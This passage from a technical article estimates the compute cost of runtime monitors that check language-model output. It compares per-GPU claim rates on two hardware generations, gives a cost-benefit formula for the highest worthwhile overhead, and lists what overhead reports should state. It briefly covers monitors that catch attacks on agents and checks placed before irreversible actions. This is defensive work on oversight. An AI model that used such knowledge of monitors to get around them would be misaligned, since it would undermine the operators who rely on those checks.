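Serving more users on each GPU also tightens the limit on overhead, even if no user sees faster text. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) compares two generations of NVIDIA hardware running Kimi K3, a large open model. Both gave each user 50 to 56 tokens per second, but the older system produced 46 tokens per second per GPU and the newer one produced 1,294. If each claim is 20 tokens long, a per-claim monitor would have to check 2.3 claims per second for each GPU in the older system and 65 for each GPU in the newer one.

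If every claim needed 5 milliseconds of GPU time, the checks would use 1.2% of a GPU for each GPU serving the model on the older system, and 32% on the newer one. The users' waiting time would allow about 12 milliseconds per claim on both systems. A monitor for the newer system therefore has to check many claims in each batch, or use a check that takes much less than 5 milliseconds.

### Why a few percent, and when to accept more

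The few percent that Dentan and colleagues call for is a reasonable default for a monitor that runs on all traffic. Even if every batch waits for the checks, an overhead of 3% requires only 30 extra servers for every 1,000. But nothing special happens at 3% or 5%, and an operator can calculate a limit from what the monitor achieves:

highest worthwhile overhead = (value of the errors caught − cost of false alarms) ÷ cost of generation.

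All three amounts are averages per answer. Suppose an answer costs 1 cent to generate and one answer in 100 contains an error that would cost the user a dollar. A monitor that catches half of these errors saves 0.5 cents per answer. If it also wrongly flags 2% of answers, and each false alarm takes 10 cents' worth of someone's time, false alarms cost 0.2 cents per answer. The remaining 0.3 cents would justify an overhead of up to 30% of the generation cost. If only one answer in 1,000 contained such an error, the monitor would save 0.05 cents per answer and lose 0.2 cents to false alarms, so it wouldn't be worth running even with no overhead.

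The same calculation applies to replacing a monitor with a slower one, counting only the additional errors the slower one catches. In MUCH, CCP more than doubled the running time for a small gain in accuracy, which would be hard to justify for ordinary questions. Rereading an agent's record is easier to justify when it catches another 16 to 18% of attacks and an attack could expose a company's passwords. But a slower monitor doesn't always detect more errors. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, linear probes caught far more invented entities than semantic entropy, which has to generate extra answers.

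Traffic volume alone doesn't change this limit, because costs and benefits both grow with the number of answers, but the timing and type of traffic matter. Running a monitor on spare capacity at night costs little, while running it at peak hours takes capacity from users or requires new hardware. If the risk is concentrated in a small part of the traffic, a cascade can keep the average overhead low.

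An agent's irreversible actions, such as sending money or deleting files, are worth checking even if the check is slow. The check has to finish before the action runs, but if the agent rarely takes such actions, even a check that takes as long as generating the command adds little time to a long task.

### What a report of overhead should state

- The model's generation time and time per output token with no monitor running, including prompt processing, and the engine settings of that run.
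- The hardware for the model and the monitor, the request rate or batch size, and the lengths of the prompts and answers.
- How long each check takes, how often it runs, and whether the time includes claim segmentation, extra samples and extracting data from the model.
- Whether the checks are inline or asynchronous, how much they delay the first and last tokens, and how many tokens the model releases between an error and its detection.
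- The mean and p99 latency, with the number of runs and the spread between them.
- The loss of throughput and KV-cache memory on a busy server.
- The monitor's accuracy at a stated false-alarm rate, with the same settings as in the timing test.
- Whether the timings come from the user's end or the server, and how they treat failed or cut-off answers, both of which IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026) lists as open issues for latency measurements.
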